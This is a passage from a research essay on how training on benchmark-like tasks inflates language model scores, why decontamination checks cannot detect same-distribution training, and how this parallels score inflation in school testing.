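Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training reinforces the attempts that score above their group's average. The environment doesn't have to include worked solutions, so a search for leaked answers has little to match.

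If every attempt receives the same reward, the model learns nothing from the task. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, calculate how often this happens when the only rewards are pass and fail. For a task that the model solves 10% of the time, a group of eight attempts gives no signal with probability 0.1⁸ + 0.9⁸, or 43%. The model therefore learns mostly from tasks it can already solve sometimes. The paper also cites Yue and colleagues, who argue that much of the gain from this kind of training comes from making the model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce. This would still benefit users, but it is different from learning new mathematics or a new programming language.

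Developers also use environments to collect a stronger model's successful attempts and fine-tune on them. SWE-Gym trained on 491 attempts by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and SWE-smith trained on 5,016 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Training data collected this way do contain solutions, though not to the benchmark's problems.

With either method, the verifier determines what counts as success. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the unit tests, some better engineered than others, and a reward based only on those tests doesn't favor the better ones. If an environment and a benchmark use the same kind of verifier, a habit that satisfies the verifier without improving the work will also raise the benchmark score.

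### IFEval and IFBench

IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions about the form of its answer, such as a limit on the number of sentences. According to *LIFT* (2026), a paper on a later, similar benchmark, IFEval has 541 prompts with one to three constraints each. All the constraints come from 25 templates, and a short Python function checks each one.

This makes IFEval's distribution easy to reproduce. A developer can take any request, add constraints from the 25 templates with new numbers or words in the blanks, and use IFEval's own checking functions as the verifier. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that NVIDIA's report on an earlier model, Nemotron-4 340B, describes generating training data from IFEval's constraints. By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval.

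*Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on an earlier open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had already raised doubts about such scores. It introduced a second test with the same structure as IFEval but different constraints, and every model tested scored well below its IFEval result. Pyatkin and colleagues followed with IFBench, which has 58 new constraints in 300 prompts. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two leading models at the time, scored below 50% on it.

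The researchers conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. The low scores alone don't establish this, because they also chose the new constraints to be hard. One requires a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, which would be hard even for a model that had never been trained for IFEval.

Their training experiments are more informative. They wrote another 29 constraints, called IFTrain, and combined them with IFEval's 25 to make training prompts. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 with reinforcement learning, using the checking functions as the verifier. The table gives the model's scores as percentages.

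| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general requests) | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU | 68.7 | 66.4 |

The gain clearly extended to new constraints. On IFBench's constraints about individual words, the score rose from 7.0% to 48.1%, though on counting it rose only from 45.3% to 53.1%. But IFBench is fairly similar to the training data. Pyatkin and colleagues divided one taxonomy of constraints between IFTrain and IFBench, and they designed the training constraints to teach copying, counting and formatting, which are also categories in the test. The result is good evidence of learning beyond particular templates, but weaker evidence about the instructions users write, because Python functions can't check many of them.

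Another set of runs combined IFTrain's 29 constraints with between 5 and 25 of IFEval's own. IFEval scores were highest with all 25, while IFBench scores depended much less on how many were added. Training on IFEval's constraints thus mainly improved performance on IFEval, which is the pattern of shallow generalization. A larger and more varied set of constraints helped models follow new ones, and so did putting several constraints in one prompt. Training with up to five or six per prompt worked better than training with up to three, although IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two.

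Even within one template, the model's performance depended partly on the numbers used in training. In one comparison, the training prompts set sentence limits between 20 and 40, while the test prompts set limits between 1 and 20. Models trained on such non-overlapping ranges consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test's ranges. Models trained on a wider range that included the test's values scored as well as those trained on the test's range, and often better.

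*VerIF* (2025) adds some evidence from outside this project. It reports that training on five types of constraint led to gains on most of IFEval's types, including some outside those five. The gains were larger on the types used in training.

The fall on AlpacaEval 2 reflects a gap in the verifier, which checked whether an answer met the constraints but not whether it was good. In one of the paper's examples, the model had to work out what price cut would maximize a flower shop's profit and include certain words, such as "shoulder" and "interview", in its answer. After training, it only repeated the required words over and over.

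To correct this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a second reward from a model that predicts human preferences. With it, the AlpacaEval 2 score was 31.6%, close to its original level, but the IFBench score rose only 4.5 points, to 30%, compared with a 19-point gain without it. Some of the larger gain may therefore have come from the model neglecting the actual request, but we can't be sure how much, because the two runs also differed in other settings, such as the number of attempts per prompt.

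### Gains on SWE-bench and on other software work

Training on SWE-bench-style tasks greatly raises SWE-bench Verified scores. Fine-tuning on SWE-Gym raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 7.0% to 20.6%, and SWE-smith raised a similar model's from about 7% to 40.2%. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026), which describes a newer collection of such tasks, reports a rise from 22.0% to 64.0% for a different model.

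Part of such a gain can come from the model learning the basics of working as an agent. Before training, Pan and colleagues' model got stuck repeating the same action on 29.4% of the problems, and training made this less common. SWE-smith also shows how easily a model picks up a working routine from its training tasks. A model trained on issues that included a failing test tried to reproduce the bug on only 127 of the 500 test problems, compared with 379 for a model trained on issues that described the bug in words.

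Training on a particular repository also helps. Yang, Lieret and colleagues generated bugs in SymPy, one of the repositories they had otherwise excluded, and trained their best model further on them. Its score on 22 SymPy problems from the benchmark rose from 33.3% to 42.4%, a gain of about two problems, but it did slightly worse elsewhere.

*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia et al., 2026) tested whether seven public models that other teams had trained on SWE-bench-style tasks had also improved at other coding tasks. The tests were 359 items across three kinds of Django task written for the study, and 341 recent programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. Django is a web framework that accounts for 46% of SWE-bench Verified, so the Django tasks should have favored the trained models. The table summarizes how the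 seven models compared with the models they started from.

| Task | Models that improved | Models that got worse | Median change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 7 | 0 | +27.4 |
| Write a Django method from its description | 6 | 1 | +2.5 |
| Finish a half-written method | 1 | 6 | −5.0 |
| Find and repair a broken method | 1 | 6 | −6.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 2 | 5 | −0.9 |

Outside SWE-bench, there were 10 improvements and 18 declines in total. The result for repair is striking because these models were trained to repair code. The gains in writing methods are small, and four of the six are measured against the same starting model. If that model scored low by chance, all four gains would look larger than they should.

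In these tests, unlike in SWE-bench, Shibaev and colleagues gave the models a single prompt and no tools, to isolate their coding ability. The tests therefore could not measure whether a model had become better at searching a repository, running tests and revising its work. The study is strong evidence against the claim that SWE-bench practice makes a model better at writing code in general, but it provides little evidence about other work that agents do with tools.

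DeepSWE-Preview is the partial exception. It improved slightly on all three Django tasks and lost 0.9 points on LiveCodeBench. Its developers trained it only by reinforcement learning, whereas the two SWE-agent-LM models in the comparison learned by imitating Claude's attempts. Reinforcement learning may do less damage to other skills, but this is only one case, and DeepSWE-Preview also started from a different model.

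### Where the gains carried over

The best evidence of wider gains comes from Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI, which sells training data and environments. They used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. Of these, 1,000 had SWE-bench's format and 700 were command-line tasks in the style of Terminal-Bench. The reward was the share of required checks that an attempt passed, or zero if the attempt broke any existing behaviour covered by the tests. They found no overlap between the training tasks and the six benchmarks they used for testing.

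| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | Main difference from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | Same format |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | Larger features |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | Another harness |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | Harder tasks, open internet |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | Harder tasks, open internet |
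| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | Work lasting hours, another harness |

(The DeepSWE benchmark is unrelated to DeepSWE-Preview.) The model improved on all six benchmarks, including four that came out after Surge had collected its data. If it had learned only the conventions of the two training formats, we would expect the gains to be concentrated on SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.1. The improvement is statistically significant when pooled over the independent task sets (p < 0.001) and for the newer benchmarks alone (p = 0.004).

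The individual figures are less certain, because each comes from a single run. Neither the four-task gain on SWE-Marathon nor the gain on SWE-Bench Pro is significant by itself. The "before" score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 comes from another organisation. On DeepSWE, the untrained model scored 26.5% in Surge's own run, compared with a public figure of 31.0%, so a change of test setup alone can shift a score by several points. On Terminal-Bench 3, the researchers left out eight of the trained model's attempts because of technical failures. Counting them as wrong would reduce its score from 12.1% to 10.8%.

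Mehta and colleagues argue that the model learned to finish its work. The untrained model's failures on DeepSWE were mostly near misses, and the median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested behaviour. In one task with 20 listed requirements, it built nearly the whole feature but put two functions in the wrong place, which made it fail 16 of 137 tests. The trained model passed all 137. The researchers chose their examples from tasks that only the trained model had solved, so the examples can't show how common the change was.

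All six benchmarks also resemble the training tasks in that the model receives a written specification and hidden automatic checks mark the result. A model that learned to satisfy every stated requirement would do better on all of them, and would also be more useful to a programmer who writes careful specifications. The experiment doesn't test work with vague or changing requirements, or work in which someone has to judge whether the code is well designed.

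Several smaller studies also found transfer. *SETA* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model in command-line environments and counted a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. The model's score rose from 15% to 24% on translating programs from C to Rust, from 7.5% to 15% on repairing small programs, and from one to six of 15 tasks on compiling real software. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) found gains on three benchmarks outside its training. The model scored lowest on the one with an unfamiliar language and verifier, although that benchmark may simply be harder.

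*daVinci-Env* (2026) reports that training on SWE-bench-style tasks raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, from 61.4% to 90.5%, while its MMLU score hardly changed. This seems to contradict Shibaev and colleagues, who found no consistent gain on short programming problems. The starting models may explain the difference. The *daVinci-Env* comparison appears to start from base models, which can gain a lot on HumanEval from almost any training in how to respond to a request. Most of the models in the Django study started as coding assistants that had already had such training.

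These results suggest that training on SWE-bench-style tasks can make a model a better agent on a fairly wide range of tasks with clear specifications and automatic checks. There is much less reason to think it improves the model's programming when it has no tools and only one attempt. The breadth of the gain probably also depends on how varied the training tasks are and on whether the model imitates another model or learns from its own attempts, but no study here varied these factors one at a time.

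### What a buyer can conclude from a vendor's results

Suppose a vendor shows that training on its environments raised a model's SWE-bench Verified score by 20 points. Mehta and colleagues describe a gain like this, on a benchmark with the same format as the training data, as the usual evidence that a training run worked. If the environments contain no test items, the buyer can conclude that they function, that their difficulty suits the model, and that training on them helps with tasks of this form. Broken verifiers or impossible tasks would be unlikely to produce such a gain. A company whose product fixes Python bugs from written issues may need little more evidence than this.

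The result doesn't show that the model needed those particular environments. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) describes a model that gained 25.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, reaching 32.4%, after training only on coding tasks of other kinds. That was slightly better than a rival model with in-domain training, at 31.2%, but well below the 40.2% reported in the SWE-smith paper. Surge also trained a model on office work with no software tasks, and its SWE-Bench Pro score rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) acknowledges that this was one run of one model, with no comparison against an equal amount of software training.

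A buyer should ask for that missing comparison. The vendor would train two copies of the same model with the same computing budget, one on its environments and the other on a general mixture of coding tasks, and test both on the same benchmarks. If the first copy leads only on SWE-bench Verified, the buyer is paying for a better score on that benchmark. If it also leads on other languages, other harnesses and other kinds of work in unfamiliar repositories, the environments have probably taught broader skills. The vendor should also report any drops in individual scores, since an average could hide one like the fall on AlpacaEval 2.

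The control benchmarks need enough tasks to detect a difference between models. If two models each solve about half the tasks and their results are independent, a 5-point difference is statistically significant only with around 770 tasks or more. Comparing the models task by task, or running each several times, reduces that number, but 20 tasks will rarely be enough.

A vendor that knows which control benchmark the buyer will use can build environments for it as well, so the buyer could choose the benchmark and keep the choice secret until training is over. *Olmo 3* guarded against a similar problem by keeping four benchmarks out of the set used for development decisions. A public control benchmark can lose its value quickly. Pyatkin and colleagues released IFTrain along with IFBench, so any developer can now train on constraints from the same taxonomy, and a high IFBench score no longer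 shows that a model can handle kinds of constraint it has not been trained on.

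## Why decontamination checks cannot detect same-distribution training

A developer can remove every test item from its training data and still train on thousands of tasks of the same kind. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,535 command-line tasks built in the five-part format of Terminal-Bench: an instruction, an environment, a reference solution, a verifier and the settings for running the task. An automated system wrote the tasks from documentation, code repositories and other professional material. The researchers decontaminated the data against benchmarks, then fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on 2,852 attempts by a stronger model. They report improvements of 14.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 13.85% on version 2.1.

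Even if the decontamination was perfect, the gain could still come from practice on Terminal-Bench's kind of task, from better command-line skills in general, or from both. The model also improved on ten other benchmarks, which suggests some wider skill, but the decontamination is not evidence for either explanation. A better search for leaked items would not have helped, because new tasks of the same kind are not leaked items.

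### The argument

1. An item-level check is a test of whether the training data depend on the particular items in the benchmark.
2. In distributional teaching to the test, the developer chooses training tasks from the benchmark distribution without using the test items, so the training data do not depend on them.
3. The check's null hypothesis, that there is no such dependence, is therefore true. A check with a false-positive rate of α flags the model with probability at most α.

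A null hypothesis is the assumption that a statistical test is designed to refute, and the false-positive rate is how often the test wrongly refutes it. In dataset inference, the null hypothesis is that the model did not train on the suspect items. Zarzecki and colleagues set the threshold at 0.1, so a valid test would wrongly flag up to one in ten models that had not trained on those items. Model B practised only on 10,000 other problems of the invented benchmark's 40 types, so the same limit applies to it as to a model that has never seen a word problem.

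In symbols, let S be the test items, T the training data and M the trained model. A check φ takes some or all of these and returns 1 for an alarm and 0 otherwise. Training computes M from T and some random choices that have nothing to do with S. If T is independent of S, then so is M, and

P(φ(T, M, S) = 1) ≤ α.

A better check finds more paraphrases or gives fewer false alarms, but it still can't detect same-distribution training. A perfect check would have no false alarms (α = 0), so it would never flag Model B.

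OLMo 2 is a real example, since its developers trained it on GSM8K's large training split and kept the test split for evaluation. Zarzecki and colleagues ran dataset inference on the test split for three sizes of the model, and the method flagged none of them. This was correct about leakage, but it did not reveal that the models had trained on problems from the same distribution. The three results match the argument's prediction but are too few to confirm it.

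### Test items and fresh items are interchangeable

Equivalently, let F be a set of fresh items, the same size as S and drawn from the same distribution. If M is independent of both sets, then (M, S, F) has the same joint distribution as (M, F, S). Whatever an auditor measures on the two sets, such as accuracy or loss, the result is as likely to be higher on F as on S.

Model B's expected accuracy is 70% on both sets. With 200 items in each set, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 3.2, or about 4.6 points, so chance alone would produce a gap of more than 9 points in about one in 20 comparisons. More items would bring Model B's gap closer to zero. For Model A, which memorized half the test, the expected gap is 30 points.

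Methods for correcting inflated scores can have the same problem. Chai and colleagues tested TED, a method from other researchers that calibrates a model's output by sampling it repeatedly. On TruthfulQA, TED cut the inflation of Mistral's score from 68.9 points to 24.8 when the model had trained on leaked copies, but only from 59.2 to 47.1 when it had trained on other items from the benchmark. The smaller reduction makes sense if the second model had few memorized answers to disrupt. But TED is imprecise, because on MMLU it lowered the scores of all the contaminated models below those of the clean ones.

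*Olmo 3* describes a behavioural check that needs no fresh items. The developers trained the base model by reinforcement learning with randomly assigned rewards. Random rewards can't teach a model mathematics, so a higher score would have suggested that the training was bringing out memorized answers. No score improved, which is some evidence against leaks but not against training on similar problems. The developers had in fact generated data for an earlier training stage specifically to raise the score on the MATH benchmark.

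### A precedent from stolen models

The argument above is a derivation from the definitions, and the nearest published proof concerns stolen models. Researchers first proposed dataset inference as a way for a company to show that a rival had trained on its private data. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, consider two neural networks of the same structure, one trained on the company's data and the other on a separate sample from the same distribution. They prove that, with probability at least one half,

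|E[p(f_V, x) − p(f_I, x)]| ≤ ε.

Here f_V is the company's model, f_I is the independent one, and p is the margin by which a model's score for the correct label of x exceeds its best score for a wrong one. The two models should therefore be hard to tell apart by their margins. The bound ε depends on the networks' weights and can be large, so the accompanying experiment is more persuasive than the proof.

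Szyller and colleagues split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, into random halves. They trained the company's model on one half and the independent model on the other. They then used dataset inference to compare how each model treated the company's images and a set of public ones. The gap in confidence scores was 1.62 for the company's model and 1.14 for the independent model. The second gap was still large enough to accuse the independent party, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁸. Testing more images strengthened the false accusation. *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2022) had found the same problem and warned that a company could use the method to frame an innocent competitor.

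The item-level check flagged a model for training on the same distribution, but this doesn't contradict the inequality, which holds only for a check whose false-positive rate is actually α. This check's rate was far higher. The reason is unclear, but the classifier behind the verdict was trained using the company's model and the same two sets of images, so it may have learned to recognize the sets themselves. Szyller and colleagues tried more training data and a larger classifier, and neither removed the false alarms.

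Both papers point out that two companies could innocently hold data from the same distribution if they bought it from one vendor that generates a separate synthetic dataset for each client. The same could happen to laboratories that buy reinforcement learning environments from one supplier.

### Searching Model B's training data

Model B's 10,000 problems are a random 2.5% of the 400,000 possible ones, so about 5 of the 200 test items should be among them by chance. The chance that there are none is below 1%, so a search would almost certainly find some, even though the developer drew the problems without looking at the test.

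The overlap grows quickly if the benchmark distribution is smaller, but the practice that remains after decontamination hardly changes:

| Possible problems | Test items expected in the training data | Problems left after removal | Left per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 5 | 9,995 | 250 |
| 40,000 | 50 | 9,950 | 249 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 9,800 | 245 |

In the last row, the training data cover the whole distribution, including every test item. An item-level check would correctly report that the entire test had leaked. But if the developer deleted all 200 test items and retrained the model, the training data would still cover almost all of the distribution.

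Removing the matches also makes the training data depend very slightly on the test items, because the data now exclude them. A set of 200 fresh problems would still include about 5 that B had trained on. If B has memorized those 5, its expected score is about 0.75 points higher on the fresh problems than on the test. An auditor looking for leaks expects the test score to be higher.

Developers sometimes claim too much for such a search. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on pretraining data, describes running the decon tool over about 62 million documents. The tool found 243 that overlapped with nine benchmarks, and the developers excluded them, "ensuring contamination-free inputs". At most, the result supports the claim that no exact or nearly exact copies of those benchmarks' items remain.

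### When the training data do depend on the test

Training data written to resemble test items depends on those items, even if no wording matches. *Olmo 3* describes tinyMATH, a dataset for which a language model generated 100 new problems from each existing MATH problem. The training text consisted of Python solutions and dialogues about the problems. The developers of OLMo 2 had made a similar dataset for GSM8K, starting from that benchmark's training problems. Problems generated from training problems don't depend on the test items, but the same procedure would create that dependence if applied to test items.

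Such data can be very effective at raising benchmark scores. The gains per billion tokens in *Olmo 3* imply that a short training run with tinyMATH raised the MATH score by about 13 points and lowered the MMLU score by about 2. Although tinyMATH was designed for MATH, the implied gain on GSM8K, another mathematics benchmark, was about 14 points.

Whether an auditor could detect training on variants of test items depends on how varied the benchmark's problems are. In the invented benchmark, 100 variants of each test item amount to 20,000 ordinary problems of the same 40 types, so training on them would help as much with fresh items as with the test items. In a benchmark of programming contests, most problems need an idea of their own, so training on variants would help more with the test items, and an auditor could detect it by comparing scores on test items and fresh ones.

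Training and test data can also depend on each other through a common source. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, generate data in which each answer has the form

y = β · x + bₑ + noise.

The features x help predict y, and bₑ is an offset that all samples from source e share. Averaging the training answers from a source gives a good estimate of its offset, which improves predictions for test samples from that source but doesn't help with new sources. A code repository can act as a source in a similar way, because a model trained on SymPy's bugs may have learned about SymPy's code in ways that help it fix other SymPy bugs. Testing on new bugs from the same repository would not reveal this advantage, but testing on bugs from other repositories might.

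The test can also influence training through scores. Suppose a developer tries 20 data mixtures and keeps the one that scores highest on a 200-item benchmark. If all 20 were equally good and their scores had independent errors, each with a standard error of 3.2 points, the highest score would overstate true accuracy by about 6 points on average. The real overstatement is probably smaller, since the mixtures share much of their data and are scored on the same items. Searching the training text would not reveal that the mixture was chosen by its test score. On fresh items, the overstatement would disappear, but any gain from practice on the same distribution would remain.

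### Alarms without leaks

Most n-gram filters would probably flag some of Model B's training problems even if no test problems had leaked. Two problems of the same type share all their wording except for the names and quantities, so a filter can wrongly flag one as a copy of the other. To avoid incidental matches, the filter in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) flags a sample only when more than half of its tokens align with a retrieved passage, but two word problems from one template could easily exceed that threshold.

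The developer could stop these matches by having a language model reword the templates. Model B would get essentially the same practice, but the filter would find far fewer matches. The earlier matches therefore did not reliably indicate same-distribution training, since they depended on how the developer happened to phrase the problems.

Comparisons with fresh items produce false alarms for a different reason. Few benchmarks are random draws from a well-defined population, because their creators select items that are clear, difficult or easy to mark. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) notes that researchers have attributed lower scores on rebuilt versions of image benchmarks, such as ImageNet, to a distribution shift.

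Such shifts can also mislead dataset inference, which assumes that the suspect and reference items come from the same distribution, as *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) acknowledges. False alarms like those on OLMo 2 are not evidence of a leak, and they are not evidence of practice either, because a model with no practice could also trigger them.

### Could a wider filter remove the practice?

A developer could try to delete all training data of the same kind as the benchmark. For the invented benchmark, this means removing all problems of the 40 types. Model B would then have no special practice, and its score would fall back to 40%. The filter would have removed the gain from that practice, which an item-level check can't do.

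Text that resembles a benchmark's tasks also teaches the skill the benchmark tests. School word problems involve rates, proportions and percentages, and a filter broad enough to remove everything like GSM8K would also remove much of the text models learn these concepts from. SWE-bench's distribution is even harder to separate from ordinary training data, because it consists of bug reports and fixes from public Python projects. To avoid losing such material, NVIDIA's pipeline for Nemotron keeps other texts on the same subject as the test items.

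Removing similar tasks from the training data does much less harm when the benchmark is narrow. A developer could remove logic-grid puzzles or murder mysteries with two suspects without losing much else that a model needs, and a score on ZebraLogic or MuSR would then be more informative about reasoning on unfamiliar tasks. However, the developer would have to decide how similar a puzzle must be to be removed, and another developer might decide differently. Their models' scores would then not be strictly comparable, even if both developers reported that their data contained no similar tasks.

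For a broad benchmark, a wide filter is more useful in an experiment than in a product. A researcher can train one copy of a model with the similar material and another without it, then compare their scores to see how much the material contributed. This doesn't show how much of the contribution came from narrow practice, because the filter would also have removed useful material.

### Familiarity with similar data

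The other objection is that some methods do react to same-distribution training. The clearest case is CoDeC, which measures whether an example from the same dataset helps the model predict an item. After Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, unseen MMLU questions scored high, even when cropped to a quarter of their length. Scores on other question-answering benchmarks rose only slightly, and scores on Project Gutenberg books did not rise.

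So CoDeC is not purely an item-level check, and it could flag Model B despite the argument about α. On OLMo 2, however, it flagged GSM8K's test split in two of the three model sizes but the training split, which the models had trained on, in only one. A method that responded reliably to either leakage or practice should have flagged the training split at least as often.

Even a reliable measure of familiarity would not show why a model is familiar with a benchmark. Model A might be familiar with it because it memorized half the items, Model B because it was trained on the 40 types, and Model C because its broad training included many similar problems. A model can also become familiar with the style of multiple-choice tests without learning more about any subject. And a very diverse dataset can score as high as 60% without any exposure, because an example from one part of it helps little with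 another.

Zawalski and colleagues suggest that, among models with similar accuracy, those with lower CoDeC scores should generalize better. This is plausible, and it would make the method useful for choosing which models to examine more closely. But confirming it requires testing the models on other tasks.

A high CoDeC score is more informative when the developer has also searched the training data thoroughly and found no copies of the benchmark. Leakage is then less likely, and training on related data becomes a better explanation for the model's familiarity with the benchmark. It is still unclear whether that training raised the benchmark score, and whether it taught the model anything that carries over to other tasks.

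### What a clean report certifies

A clean decontamination report shows only that a particular search, with a stated threshold, found no remaining matches between certain training data and certain test items. A search of the pretraining data doesn't cover the prompts used in reinforcement learning, for example. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* also mentions that test questions can enter the training data through records of calls to a closed model, which a search of web text would miss.

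The search's error rate also matters. If a search finds 80% of reworded test items and the developer removes the 40 it found, about 10 probably remain. A developer can estimate the error rate by planting altered test items in the data, as NVIDIA did. If a developer reports only that the search found nothing, readers can't tell whether the dataset is clean or the search missed the test items.

If the search was thorough and nothing else tied the training to the test items, the report supports using the score to estimate performance on the benchmark distribution, as far as the items represent it. The same report could be accurate for both Model B and Model C. The report contains no information about how many tasks of the same kind the developer trained on or how the model performs on other kinds.

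A record of where the training tasks came from can supply some of that information. Zarzecki and colleagues recommend transparent records over statistical checks for claims about leaked items, and the case for such records is even stronger for same-distribution training. A developer knows whether it used a benchmark's training split, ran the benchmark's construction script on new repositories, or bought environments in the benchmark's format. It can disclose this and the number of tasks while keeping the tasks themselves private.

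## What it is to have the skill a benchmark measures

A full record of Model B's training would list 10,000 practice problems of the benchmark's 40 types. We can't tell from the record alone whether the model learned to solve word problems or its developer taught to the test, because the answer depends on what we count as the skill. Researchers who study school tests argued about this, using years of state test results, long before anyone trained a language model.

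### Teaching the items or the curriculum

*Teaching to the Test?* (ASCD, 2001), by the UCLA education professor James Popham, distinguishes teaching the material a test samples from teaching the test's own items. In Popham's example, a school district wants pupils to know 500 vocabulary words and tests them on 25. If the test supports valid conclusions, a pupil who gets 60% of the 25 right knows about 60% of the 500. Popham calls lessons directed at the 500 words "curriculum-teaching" and lessons directed at the test's items "item-teaching", as when a teacher photocopies the test and drills next year's pupils on the 25 words.

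The drill teaches pupils something, but far less than the score suggests. Suppose a pupil knows 100 of the 500 words, spread evenly across the list, so she knows about 5 of the 25 on the test. After the drill she gets all 25 right and has learned about 20 new words. She now knows about 120 words, or 24% of the list, but she scores 100% on the test.

Popham also counts practice on "clone" items as item-teaching. Suppose a test question is about how many pears Gloria has left if she starts with 14 and eats 3, and the teacher sets a practice question in which Joe has 14 bananas and eats 3. Only the fruit and the child have changed, so the pupil does the same thinking. Popham groups clones with the items themselves because, after practice on either, we can no longer infer from the score how much of the wider body of knowledge the pupil has.

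By this standard, Model B's developer was item-teaching, since the practice problems are clones of the test items. SWE-Gym is harder to classify. Each of its bugs needs its own repair, so they are not clones of SWE-bench's bugs, but training on them is much narrower than teaching software engineering. Popham's two categories do not fit practice on new tasks of one narrow kind well, and most of the hard cases for language models involve such practice.

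In a later column, ASCD's *Teaching to the Test* (2004), Popham recommends dropping the phrase "teaching to the test" because some educators use it to mean drilling the test's items and others use it to mean teaching what the items represent. He imagines a superintendent who urges teachers to teach to the tests, meaning that they should teach the curriculum, but the teachers start drilling items.

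Popham found no practical way to detect item-teaching. He considers a fictional teacher whose classes rise from the 45th percentile to the 83rd after she borrows a copy of the test. She would not admit this in a survey. If the school asked for her practice materials, she would remove the incriminating ones first, and she would teach a model lesson on the day of an announced visit. Surprise visits take a lot of time and force the principal to police teachers. Pupils can't reliably judge how similar two questions are. The jump in scores doesn't prove item-teaching either, since a school might get the same jump by teaching reading to pupils who previously couldn't understand the questions.

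Popham's difficulty was mostly that teachers could hide what they did. A developer can keep an exact copy of everything it trained a model on, but it still has to decide how to classify that training, which makes Popham's other recommendation relevant. He argues that schools should use only tests that come with a clear description of the knowledge or skills they represent. Without one, a teacher under pressure can aim only at the test items.

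### Why scores can rise without the skill

In *Measuring Up*, Daniel Koretz (2008), who teaches educational measurement at Harvard, gives a fuller account of practices that fall between cheating and good teaching. He begins with the principle that a test is a very small sample of behaviour, from which people estimate mastery of a very large domain. In his example, a magazine publisher tests internship applicants on 40 words. If someone teaches the applicants those 40 words on their way in, the scores no longer show who has the larger vocabulary, even though the test was sound and the applicants really do know the words. Koretz calls this score inflation, a rise in scores without a matching rise in mastery of the domain they are meant to represent.

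He distinguishes seven kinds of test preparation. Teaching more effectively, teaching more and working harder can produce real gains. Cheating is plainly bad. Reallocation, alignment and coaching can produce real gains, score inflation or both.

Reallocation means shifting time and effort towards the material on the test. This is often desirable, as when test results show that pupils are weak in algebra. But it takes time from other topics, and if a neglected topic is also an important part of the domain, scores overstate what pupils know. Koretz treats alignment, which means matching teaching and tests to official standards, as reallocation.

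Coaching concentrates on small details of the test, many of which have nothing to do with the subject. For example, pupils learn to answer multiple-choice questions by eliminating wrong options, which is useless when there are no options to eliminate. Coaching can make pupils seem to know more than they do, even about the tested material. Reallocation doesn't do that, since a pupil drilled on 40 words does know them.

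Reallocation and coaching both have counterparts in the training of language models. When Apple's researchers selected web text to match certain benchmarks, they found a trade-off that looks like reallocation. Newer models' lead on MMLU looks more like the result of coaching, since it nearly vanished without lettered options. Koretz adds that a little coaching can make scores more valid if the format is unfamiliar, as when young children first fill in bubbles on an answer sheet. The Pythia models are a similar case, because they needed practice with multiple-choice questions before MMLU could measure them fairly.

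Koretz explains in an interview that score inflation requires a test's content, format, style or scoring to be at least somewhat predictable (Eduwonkette, 2008, *What Does Educational Testing Really Tell Us?*). He borrows the phrase "unfamiliar particulars" from Audrey Qualls, who held that pupils with real gains can perform well when they meet them.

Tests are predictable partly because their makers want reliable scores. Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, points out that comparing this year's results with last year's requires already knowing the difficulty of some items. Test makers therefore repeat items, often 20% or more of the previous year's test, or try new ones on pupils first. They are more likely to keep items in a style that works well in these trials, so item writers produce more in that style. Teachers can then collect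 old tests and drill pupils on the repeated items and the usual formats.

Most language model benchmarks are even more predictable, because developers reuse exactly the same items for years to compare new models with old ones.

Making a benchmark more realistic does not fully solve the problem. Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, argues that aligning a test with the curriculum doesn't protect it against score inflation. Even a test containing only important material omits most of the domain, and teachers can neglect whatever it omits. The same reasoning applies to a benchmark of real bug reports, however carefully its creators chose them.

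### State tests compared with a national test

In the 1990s, several American states began to reward or punish schools according to test scores, and scores rose quickly. Researchers compared the state results with those of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) to find out whether pupils had learned more. The national test has no consequences for pupils or teachers, and its questions aren't tied to any one state's curriculum. Each pupil answers only a sample of the questions, so the test can cover more of the subject than one pupil would have time for.

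Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared NAEP with the Texas state test, TAAS. Pupils had to pass TAAS to graduate from high school, and its scores affected teachers' evaluations and sometimes their pay. To put the two tests on one scale, the researchers used effect sizes:

effect size = (later average − earlier average) / standard deviation of the scores.

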